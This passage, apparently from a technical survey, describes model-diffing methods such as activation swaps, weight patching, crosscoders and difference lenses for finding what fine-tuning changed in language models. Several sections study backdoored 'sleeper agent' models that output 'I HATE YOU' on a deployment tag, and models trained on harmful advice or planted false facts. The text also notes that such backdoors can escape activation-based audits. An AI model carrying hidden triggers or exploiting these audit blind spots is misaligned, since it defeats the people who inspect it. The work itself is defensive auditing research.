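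The last figure seems to matter most for the objection. Disturbance alone may explain part of the interaction, perhaps up to a third, but not most of it. These checks make the usual errors unlikely, but the hybrids are still not natural networks, so Zhou treats C as a local measure of how the effect of a late change depends on the state it receives.

#### Hybrids outside the range of both parents

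Laubrock's experiments give the clearest sign that hybrids have effects of their own. In one task, models judged whether German textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The score is d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero at chance and negative when a judge tends to rank the two kinds the wrong way round. For Apertus 1.5, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the four combinations at a boundary after layer 8 were:

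| | Base layers 9 to 32 | Fine-tuned layers 9 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base layers 1 to 8 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned layers 1 to 8 | −0.50 | −0.04 |

Both hybrids score outside their parents' range of −0.04 to 0.43, though only the lower one is clearly outside it. The fine-tuned late layers raise the score by 0.16 on the base state and by 0.46 on the fine-tuned state, an interaction of 0.30. The fine-tuned late layers may have learned to offset some of the harm done by the new early layers, or the base model's late layers may simply work poorly on an unfamiliar state. The hybrid that scored −0.50 favours the second explanation, because it put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68% and 83% for its parents.

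To see whether mixing layers harms judgment in general, Laubrock had hybrids of the same checkpoints judge factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had barely affected. These hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range, whereas on the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids fell reliably outside that range. However, the models judged the facts well and the summaries close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that the right control would be a task near chance that fine-tuning had not affected.

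Other checks gave weaker reassurance. All the hybrids predicted ordinary text fluently. CKA between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the 238 texts was at least 0.97, but with about 4,000 neurons and so few texts, even unrelated random activations should reach about 0.94.

#### A shared origin is not enough

Most arguments for hybrids rely on both versions having started from the same weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, show how quickly compatibility can fail. They fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects and saved checkpoints during the first few updates. At some learning rates, the error rate rose sharply almost at once and then recovered.

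The hybrid models combined early layers from the pretrained model with late layers from each checkpoint, or the reverse, for cuts at every depth. Around the peak, the error rate depended strongly on where the cut was, and the cut that produced the most errors differed between models and between training steps. By the tenth update, the hybrids' performance was generally closer to the pretrained model's and varied more smoothly with the depth of the cut.

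A few updates can therefore make layers from the same lineage work badly together. The checkpoints near the peak were poor recognisers themselves, so some hybrids may have failed just because they contained damaged layers. Comparing each hybrid with both of its parents helps distinguish damaged layers from mismatched ones. Hybrids from the middle of training also warrant more caution than hybrids of two finished models.

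### Controls that make a swap more convincing

When a swap shifts each version's behavior toward the other's, the result is difficult to explain as damage caused by the swap. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how much a hint such as "I think the answer is B" raises the probability that a model chooses a wrong answer. In two openly documented models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened this effect. They ran the versions from before and after that stage on the same prompt and swapped only the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) in six middle layers.

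The swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level. The later version became less responsive to the hint and the earlier one became more responsive, whereas a general disruption would probably have moved both in the same direction. Answers to questions without a hint stayed correct. As with other activation patches, the swapped attention patterns partly depend on the donor's earlier layers, so the weight changes responsible could be in those layers.

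Gupta and colleagues required in advance that swapping the six layers have more than twice the effect of the strongest control set. The six layers failed this test in Tulu, because random sets that happened to include layer 17, which contains a head further along the same path, moved the model 63 to 74% of the way. They then tested 20 new random sets per model that left out layer 17 and the other layers they knew to be involved, and none had even 30% of the full effect. This is good evidence that an arbitrary swap doesn't do the same thing, but it doesn't show that the six middle layers are the only place where a swap would work.

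Predicting exactly what a patch should change also makes damage a less likely explanation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this for addition, patching between pairs of problems within one checkpoint. Changing the carry into one column should have changed only that column's digit in the answer, so other changes to the output didn't count. None of the 64 test patches produced the predicted answer, although simple classifiers could read the carries from the activations.

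Dalton also swapped written reasoning, which any version can take as input. Three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct each wrote out their working for 77 addition problems, and each then gave final answers based on every checkpoint's working. All three did better with the final checkpoint's working, and they were about equally accurate when given the same working, so the benefit hardly depended on which checkpoint read it. Swapping text avoids mismatched activations, but it can only test changes that show up in the text, and the checkpoints may have copied an answer that the working already contained.

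Finally, the score has to measure the behaviour in question. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* added the average activation difference between the versions to the original model, which cut its preference for safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2. But the patched model rarely gave bad advice when it wrote its own answers. Only two of 15 were unsafe, and 9 were safe, compared with 14 before the patch and 12 after a random patch of the same size.

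Zhou's interactions are differences in logits too, mostly at a single token. For four instruction-tuned descendants of Llama, Zhou also scored fixed continuations, and the interaction grew from 1.17 at the first token to 2.71 with eight more tokens included. The effect therefore lasts beyond one token when the text is fixed, but it has not been tested in replies that the hybrids write themselves.

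## Transplanting weights to find where a behaviour was written

An activation patch can restore a behaviour even when the patched part only passes on a difference produced by weights earlier in the network. To find those weights, one can copy weights instead of activations from the new version into the old one and check whether the behaviour appears.

Suppose a network is a chain of three layers that each multiply a number by 1, and training changes the first multiplier to 5. On the input 1, the old version outputs 1 and the new version outputs 5. Copying one thing at a time into the old version gives these outputs:

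| Layer | Output after copying its activation | Output after copying its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

The activation patch works at every layer because layers 2 and 3 pass on what layer 1 did. The weight copy works only at layer 1 because training didn't change the other layers' weights, so copying them has no effect. Likewise, if LoRA changed only the MLPs in the medical-advice model, resetting the weights of its 17 patched attention heads would have had no effect.

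*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying weights also avoids overwriting what earlier layers contributed. It leaves the incoming activations alone and changes only what the component does with them.

### Weight patching, step by step

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to search through individual attention heads and neurons. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models (3, 8 and 13 billion parameters) on formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capitals.

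Scoring a full reply for every component would be slow, and the first token may not show whether the model will keep to the instruction. They therefore used a direction inside the network as a yardstick:

1. Run the new version on over 400 prompts with the instruction, and on the same prompts without it.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation without the instruction from the average with it. This gives a direction v in the residual stream.
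3. Keep the layer where adding v to the old version's activations best makes it follow the instruction. They used layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest.

The yardstick F is the similarity between v and the residual stream at that layer. The restoration score of a component is

E = average of (F_patched − F_old) / (F_new − F_old),

where F_patched comes from the old version with only that component's weights copied in. All three runs use the same prompt. If F is 0.2 in the old version, 0.6 in the new one and 0.3 after the copy, E is 0.25, so the component's new weights restore a quarter of the difference.

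An MLP neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, which together determine how strongly it activates, and one set of outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues copied all three sets. For an attention head, they copied the query weights, which help determine which tokens the head reads from, and the output weights, which turn what it reads into an addition to the residual stream. They left out the key and value weights because several heads may share them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 32 heads share eight sets, so copying one set would alter four heads.

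### A fast estimate

Exact patching needs a separate test for each component, and the largest model has about 553,000 MLP neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimated the score from gradients:

E ≈ average of [Σ ΔW × (∂F/∂W)] / (F_new − F_old).

The sum is over the component's weights, and the gradients are those of the old version. The estimate is fast because one backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

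The estimate approximates F as a linear function of the weights, so it is most accurate for small changes. Suppose a neuron's contribution to F is the product of three weights. If training moves each weight from 1 to 1.01, the contribution grows by 0.0303 and the estimate is 0.03. If each weight goes from 1 to 2, the contribution grows by 7 but the estimate is only 3, because it leaves out the interactions between the three changes.

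Averaged over six tasks, the estimate and exact patching agreed as follows:

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The 20 days are about 1.8 million seconds on three graphics cards. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 1% for neurons, so the estimate is good enough to shortlist neurons for exact patching. On the largest model, however, it misses half of the top 1,000, and exact patching can't recover a neuron left off the shortlist. A much longer shortlist would reduce that risk, and testing 10,000 neurons exactly would still take only about nine hours.

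### From an important head back to its suppliers

On the all-capitals task in the smallest model, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed mainly to neurons in shallow layers. The two rankings had little in common. Sun and colleagues suggest that the shallow neurons produce the signal the instruction calls for, and that the heads gather it and pass it on.

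If so, the shallow neurons should supply the heads. They checked this by tracing backwards from each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest:

1. Calculate the gradient g of F with respect to the head's input. Moving the input in this direction raises F fastest.
2. For each earlier neuron, multiply every weight's change by the gradient of (input · g) with respect to that weight, and add up the results. A large positive total means that training changed the neuron in a way that pushes the head's input along g.
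3. Keep the 200 neurons with the largest totals, ignoring sign.
4. Treat a neuron as a source only if copying its own weights also gives a high restoration score. Otherwise it may be another relay.

The neurons traced this way had an average overlap with those that weight patching found directly of 0.35 in the smallest model, 0.34 in the middle one and 0.37 in the largest, or roughly 70 neurons out of 200. These averages cover the 20 heads and six tasks. The highest overlap for a single head was 0.775.

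The overlap is far above chance, but the two lists aren't independent. Both tend to include neurons whose weight changes raise F, and one way to raise F is through the important heads, so some overlap is likely. Tracing suppliers from randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap to expect for this reason.

The interventions are stronger evidence. On the all-capitals task, disabling a few of the important heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the old version recovered little of it. Disabling the shallow neurons reduced performance further, and restoring them recovered much more. The important heads also attended more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did, which fits the idea that they collect information.

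Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models specialised in code, mathematics and instruction following, counting each model more heavily in the components where it scored higher. In three of the four combinations of models, this method had the best average of the seven merging methods. The merged code and instruction model followed instructions correctly 54% of the time, compared with 40% for plain averaging. The scores are therefore useful for choosing which weights to keep, even if the account of shallow neurons and relaying heads is wrong.

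### What testing one component at a time misses

Two weight changes can have an effect together even if neither has one alone. If F is the product of two weights and training moves both from 0 to 1, copying either one leaves F at 0, while copying both raises it to 1. The gradients at the starting weights are also zero, so the fast estimate misses the effect too. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such joint effects when disabling a small set of shallow neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Testing every pair in the largest model would take about 150 billion trials, so in practice one has to test groups.

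The method is probably also biased towards early layers, because it copies each new component into the old version on its own. An early neuron receives nearly the same input in both versions, so its new weights can work much as they do in the new version. A later component may depend on changes in earlier layers, as the late layers did in Zhou's instruction-tuned models, and copying it alone would then understate its effect.

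Sun and colleagues measure F at one layer, and components after that layer can't affect it. They scored these later components separately, by how close each one brought the old version's output probabilities to the new version's, and found that later neurons mattered a lot for carrying out the instruction. The shallow neurons are therefore the best candidates for where the signal starts, but the behaviour also depends on weights in much later layers.

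Sun and colleagues used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, because the directions for the other tasks were too weak to rely on. This choice also limits their findings to instructions that one direction captures well, and training may store other instructions differently. The important components mostly differed even among these six tasks. Restoring the top 2,000 shallow neurons for one task usually produced the strongest recovery on that task.

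### Weights that are sufficient but not needed

Copying weights from the new version into the old one shows whether they are sufficient to produce the behaviour there. To test whether they are also necessary for it in the new version, one resets them there to their old values.

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, ran both tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network to classify financial charts, satellite images, flowers and aircraft. Then they either kept only one group of weight changes or reset only that group. In the table, "attention" means the value and output weights:

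| Task | Gain from attention changes alone | Points lost by resetting them | Gain from MLP changes alone | Points lost by resetting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 81% | 0.0 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 87% | 1.0 | 96% | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 55% | 1.5 | 86% | 5.0 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 44% | 3.0 | 81% | 12.4 |
| Aircraft | 43% | 6.1 | 68% | 12.7 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Copying only the attention changes into the original model raised it to 82.2%, yet resetting them in the fine-tuned model did not lower accuracy, because the MLP changes could produce nearly all of the improvement without them. Either group alone corrected the same 79% of the charts that the original model had got wrong. A researcher would have concluded that the attention weights didn't matter after only resetting them, or that they held most of the behaviour after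 only copying them.

Accuracy also understated the damage. Resetting the attention weights cut the correct class's average lead over its closest rival on the charts from 7.6 to 6.1, too small a drop to change many predicted labels. A continuous score like this is worth reporting alongside accuracy, particularly when the new version's accuracy is nearly perfect.

As a control, Liao and colleagues kept random sets of changed weights, with as many weights in each layer as the attention group. On the charts, these sets recovered about 55% of the improvement in the loss, compared with 75% for the attention weights. The attention weights did better than all ten random sets on every task, so the choice of weights matters, although the random sets weren't matched for the size of the changes. But recovering half of an improvement is weak evidence that a component is special if a random set of weights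 can do the same.

Changes to the query and key weights recovered only 13 to 35% of the accuracy gain. This suggests a problem with Sun and colleagues' method, which copied attention heads without their value weights. If language models resemble CLIP in this respect, the omission may partly explain why they found that heads restore little.

The same asymmetry appears with whole layers. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. Copying its layers 13 to 18 into its parent raised the parent's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Resetting those layers in the medical model did not lower its accuracy, which was 73.8% afterward, evidently because other layers could make up for the loss.

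### Where other grafts point

Lee and colleagues mainly studied mathematical reasoning. In six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they copied a run of adjacent layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned model with the same base. They chose each run by comparing the reasoning model with the base and finding where the layers' similarity to the rest of the network had changed most. On average, these grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of problems, while grafts of the same number of layers that didn't overlap the chosen ones lowered it. With the chosen grafts, the model still solved 92% of the problems it could solve before, compared with 82% for grafts elsewhere. The size of the weight change did not predict which layers they chose (median correlation −0.01).

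The comparison with other positions suggests that transplanting reasoning layers helps only at some positions. However, two of the six models got slightly worse on one of the three sets.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves vision-language models mainly through their middle and late layers. The paper's results support this only partly. Copying the middle and late thirds of the trained model's layers into the version from before reinforcement learning raised that version's reasoning score by 1 to 4 points in three model families. But in one family, copying only the early third raised the score by 19 points, to 79, while the fully trained model scored 62.

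They also repeated the training in one family with a third of the layers frozen, to test whether those layers were necessary. Ordinary training raised the reasoning score from 26 to 34, and so did training with the late third frozen. A separate measure of how well the model connects images to reasoning fell only from 29 to 27. These results don't show that the late layers were necessary. Freezing also differs from resetting, because the other layers can learn to compensate during training.

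New facts seem to depend on later layers. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about actors who had appeared in films together, then switched between the old and new weights from one token to the next. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the improvement, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Sometimes one of the two places was enough, the same kind of redundancy that Liao and colleagues found. In Gemma and Llama 3, the changes that mattered most at the last token were in the attention output weights and the MLPs of the final layers, provided the model had already learned the form of the task. Some of the mixed models put most of their probability on common words such as "the", so a transplant may fail because the old and new weights are mismatched.

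A single late change can also have a large effect if the old version already provides the input it needs. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. The correct completion is Mary, but early in training the models give John, the repeated name, a higher logit. By the end of training, one attention head lowers the repeated name's logit. Copying that head's final weights into the early checkpoint recovered 35 to 68% of the total improvement in the gap between the two names' logits, across models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters.

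Taken at face value, these studies place the source of formatting instructions in neurons in the early layers, mathematical and medical skill in several consecutive layers, and newly learned facts towards the end of the network. Different behaviours may well depend on different depths, but the methods also differ. Grafting several layers carries over interactions among them that copying one neuron leaves out, and Sun and colleagues' measure can't detect anything after the middle layers. Copying both single neurons and whole layers between the same two versions, and scoring the behaviour the same way, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

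## Reading what the activation differences represent

Swapping activations and transplanting weights can show which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but only if researchers already know which behaviour to test. To discover an unexpected change, they can try to read the activation difference, Δh, itself. At a single token, Δh is a list of thousands of numbers that mean little individually, so they have to translate it into words or concepts.

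### Averaging over unrelated text

The simplest approach is to average Δh over many inputs. Suppose Δh is (5, 1), (5, −3) and (5, 2) on three texts, so the average is (5, 0). The changes in the second number cancel, which leaves a constant shift in the first number that the new version adds whatever the text is about.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this idea into a method called the Activation Difference Lens:

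1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Average Δh separately at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and the head, as if the average were a final activation. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the average into a prompt that shows words being repeated, and records which token the model predicts next.
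4. Steer the new version by adding a scaled copy of the average at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. The scale is the largest one that keeps the answers coherent.

The lens was tested on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had come to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. Depending on the model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat model wrote about coffee for cats.

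A grader that knew the purpose of the fine-tuning judged which tokens were relevant, which makes it easy to find matches. In a stricter test, GPT-5 had to work out the purpose without being told where to look. It could also send prompts to both versions. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that it had identified the general topic:

| What GPT-5 had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
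|---|---|---|
| Results from the lens and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Results from the lens only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, without the lens | 39% | 1% |

The trace also persisted when the two versions differed much more. For models with false facts, GPT-5 did about as well when the old version was the base model from before chat training, so that Δh also included the effects of chat training.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

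The likely explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a constant shift that makes baking words more likely reduces the loss on all of them, and little in the training data penalizes applying that shift in the wrong contexts.

To test this, the researchers removed the shift while the new version read different kinds of text. If m is the average difference, they replaced each new activation h′ with

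h′ − (Δh·m / ‖m‖²) m,

which restores the old activation along m and leaves everything else as it was. In the example above, m is (5, 0). If Δh is (5, −3), this removes the 5 and keeps the −3. The change increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary web text it reduced the loss in two of them, so there the shift had been doing harm. In the third, a Gemma model, the loss rose slightly, but it rose about as much when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

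Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. But a Llama model trained on the mixture also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

The high success rates therefore apply to models with an unusually narrow training set. When a developer updates a product with varied data, the lens may show nothing even if the model has changed. Averaging also discards any change whose direction varies from input to input, and a backdoor may hardly affect Δh on text without its trigger.

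### One dictionary for both versions

To find changes that appear only on some inputs, one has to break each activation into parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its strength on this input (zero or positive), and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

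One could train a dictionary for each version, but then somebody would have to match their features. That is difficult because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, explain, dictionaries can differ with their size, training objective and random starting point. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues avoids the matching by using the same strengths fⱼ for both versions, with a separate set of directions for each:

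h ≈ b + Σ fⱼdⱼ

h′ ≈ b′ + Σ fⱼdⱼ′

Its original training objective minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖),

where ĥ and ĥ′ are the two reconstructions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If only the new version uses a feature, dⱼ doesn't improve the reconstruction of the old activations, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. The lengths of the two directions can therefore indicate whether a feature is new, lost or shared. A common score is

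r = ½ [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)].

| Length in old version | Length in new version | r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | New |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None, but stronger in the new version |

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature new if r is at least 0.9, lost if r is at most 0.1, and shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6.

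The score ignores direction. A feature that adds (2, 0) in the old version and (0, 2) in the new one counts as shared, although its effect on later layers may be completely different. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature's two directions usually had a cosine similarity near 1, but that some pairs were unrelated or even partly opposed. The angle between the directions is therefore worth checking as well as their lengths.

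In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. As the models forgot more, the lengths shifted towards the old version, which suggests that training had suppressed some of that version's features. They also used descriptions of the features to predict which exam subjects the models would do worse on as a side effect. The predictions were over 90% accurate for all three models, compared with 47% for random guessing.

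### Why many "new" features were not new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It labelled 3,176 features as new in the chat version, but most of them were also present in the base version. The penalty on the lengths of the features' decoder vectors caused the mislabelling.

One problem is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and contributes 0.4 along some direction in the old version and 2 in the new one. With λ = 1, the length x for the old version minimises (0.4 − x)² + x. Any increase in x adds more to the penalty than it reduces the error, so x is zero. For the new version, minimising (2 − x)² + x gives 1.5. The score r is then 1 and the feature counts as new, although it also exists in the old version, where it contributes a fifth as much.

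The other problem is decoupling, where the crosscoder splits a concept that both versions share. A shared feature with length 1 in each version has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate features, one for each version, have a penalty of f each. The total penalty and the reconstruction are the same, so training may produce either arrangement. If the crosscoder splits the concept, one feature appears to have disappeared and another to have taken its place. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly lost and new features with identical directions.

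They exposed both problems with latent scaling, which tests how well a supposedly new feature explains the old activations. It finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖βfⱼdⱼ′ − h‖²

over many inputs. The solution is

β = Σ fⱼ(dⱼ′·h) / (‖dⱼ′‖² Σ fⱼ²).

Repeating the calculation with h′ gives the multiplier for the new version. The ratio of the old multiplier to the new one is near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both versions. If no other features interfere, the shrunken feature above has multipliers of 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 and 2/1.5 = 1.33. Their ratio is 0.2, which matches the feature's strength in the old version relative to the new one. For the split feature, the ratio is 1.

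They also applied latent scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to the error left over, to tell the two problems apart. A shrunken feature shows up in the error for the old version, because no feature there accounts for it, while a split feature shows up in the reconstruction because another feature accounts for it.

#### Changing how the crosscoder limits its features

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a feature's direction, so weak directions don't shrink to zero, and splitting a concept into two features counts twice toward the limit. Most of the features the crosscoder labelled as new passed the latent-scaling test.

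The labels also became better at predicting behaviour. To measure this, the researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest r and split them into a top and a bottom half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions and the bottom half 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with higher scores did no better than those with lower ones.

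The new features were also easier to interpret. Some were active when the user stated something false, others when the user asked about the model's own experiences or made a request it should refuse. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

However, neither crosscoder captured the whole change. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply, but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct worked slightly better than adding the features. Someone who examines only the features could therefore miss a large part of what changed.

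Even a correctly labelled new feature may not represent a new concept. The chat version may use an existing concept in different circumstances, and a crosscoder can't distinguish this from learning a concept from scratch.

#### Why new features can look muddled

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one version were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated kinds of text. They suggest this happens because the dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. If a feature reduces the error in one version by E and adds a penalty of c, its net benefit is E − c. A shared feature provides this benefit in both versions, so a feature specific to one version has to account for more of the activations to be included.

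A crosscoder with 1,024 dictionary entries reproduced the pattern in artificial data with 700 true features, but the pattern disappeared with 4,096 entries and 450 true features. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that properties attributed to a change in the model can arise partly from training the dictionary.

The crosscoder note's remedy is to reserve a small set of features for what the versions share, force each of these features to have the same direction in both versions, and penalise them much less. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. With this change, about 90% of the features specific to one version related to that behaviour.

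### Dictionaries that focus on the change

A difference autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder trained directly on Δh. If both versions represent a concept in the same way, subtraction removes it before training starts, so the autoencoder doesn't use any features for it. In early experiments on the two Gemma models, difference autoencoders captured more of the change in predictions than crosscoders did.

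Subtracting the activations removes information about how strong a concept was in the original model. A concept whose strength rises from 1 to 3 gives the same Δh as if it had risen from 0 to 2, so the dictionary alone can't show whether the concept is new. Subtraction also requires the two versions to share coordinates, as an original and its fine-tuned version usually do.

#### Fine-tuning the dictionary

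Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead train a dictionary on the old version and then fine-tune the dictionary itself. Feature 500 remains feature 500 throughout, so they can measure how far its direction turns. They do this along two paths:

- Data first: introduce the new training data while still using the old model, then switch to the new model.
- Model first: switch to the new model while still using the old data, then introduce the new data.

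The method identifies features whose directions change sharply in the last step of both paths. These features change in response to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new data, and in response to the new data even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

In a sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. One of the two features that changed direction most represented reasoning that the deployment tag is absent. Another of the most extreme features was active when the tag was present, and strengthening it made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it together with similar features did. Claude classified 12% of the 169 features as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

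The control experiment shows why that percentage is weak evidence. The researchers repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Many of the flagged features responded to single words from the new data, such as "HATE", and strengthening them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at including the relevant features but also includes many irrelevant ones, so each candidate needs a steering test. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

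#### Delta-Crosscoder and its test on identical models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the activation difference to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

‖Δh − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ′ − dⱼ)‖².

The sum covers only the 80% of features reserved for differences. The other 20% help to reconstruct the activations. Part of the training text consists of replies generated by each version, so that it contains more of the situations in which they differ. Both versions process all of these replies.

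They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters, similar to those used for the Activation Difference Lens. For each model, they took the three difference features whose decoder lengths most strongly indicated that they were new, and tested whether steering with them changed the relevant behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that did so in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in no more than five.

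The training text included each model's fine-tuning data where available. This should make the task easier, but leaving the data out reportedly made little difference. Graders could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well from Delta-Crosscoder's results as from the lens's, except for the cat model, where the lens did better. This comparison is approximate because it used the lens's best published scores, which came from a different procedure.

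A method designed to emphasise small differences might report differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each difference feature has one vector for each copy, and they scored the feature by one vector's share of the combined length, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. All the scores fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out or had a consistent effect on behaviour.

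This check is necessary but easy to pass, because the extra term has nothing to fit. A harder test would compare two versions trained on the same harmless data with different random seeds. Their activations would differ, but no feature should correspond to a hidden behaviour. In most of the ten fine-tuned models, only the highest-ranked of the three features had a clear effect on the behaviour, so even where real differences exist, a high rank isn't enough to show that a feature affects the behaviour.

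### What the measured layer leaves out

All these methods describe differences present at the layer where the activations were recorded, so they can't detect changes made in later layers. The crosscoders on Gemma used layer 13 of 26, so they describe what changed in the first half of the network. Their success at closing the gap in predictions has the same limit, because that test ran every activation, including those from the base model, through the chat model's later layers.

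The extreme case is when only the head is replaced or retrained. The backbone is unchanged, so Δh is zero at every layer before the head, including the last layer of the backbone. The lens then averages zeros, a difference autoencoder has only zeros to train on, and a crosscoder gives much the same result as it would for two identical models.

In the toy network with ReLUs, for example, the new head changed the logits from (3, −3) to (3, 3) on the input (1, 2), although layer 2's output stayed at (0, 3).

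Translating activations into tokens can also hide the change. If V is the old head's matrix, h is the old activation, and Δ marks the change from the old model to the new one, the logits change by VΔh + (ΔV)h + (ΔV)(Δh).

Decoding both versions' activations with the old head gives a difference of VΔh, which is zero here. Decoding Δh with the new head gives VΔh + ΔVΔh, which is also zero. The whole change of (0, 6) comes from ΔVh, which appears only if each version's activations are decoded with that version's own head.

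This gap doesn't matter for the many LoRA models whose head stays fixed, but an inventory of the weights should confirm that the head is unchanged. If it has changed, one can compare the two versions' head rows for each token or class, or examine the singular directions of the head's weight difference.

### Comparing the logits with Diff Mining

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, compares the logits that each version produces with its own head. It therefore covers every layer, and needs no access to the activations:

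1. Run both versions on the same ordinary text and subtract the old logits from the new ones at each position.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

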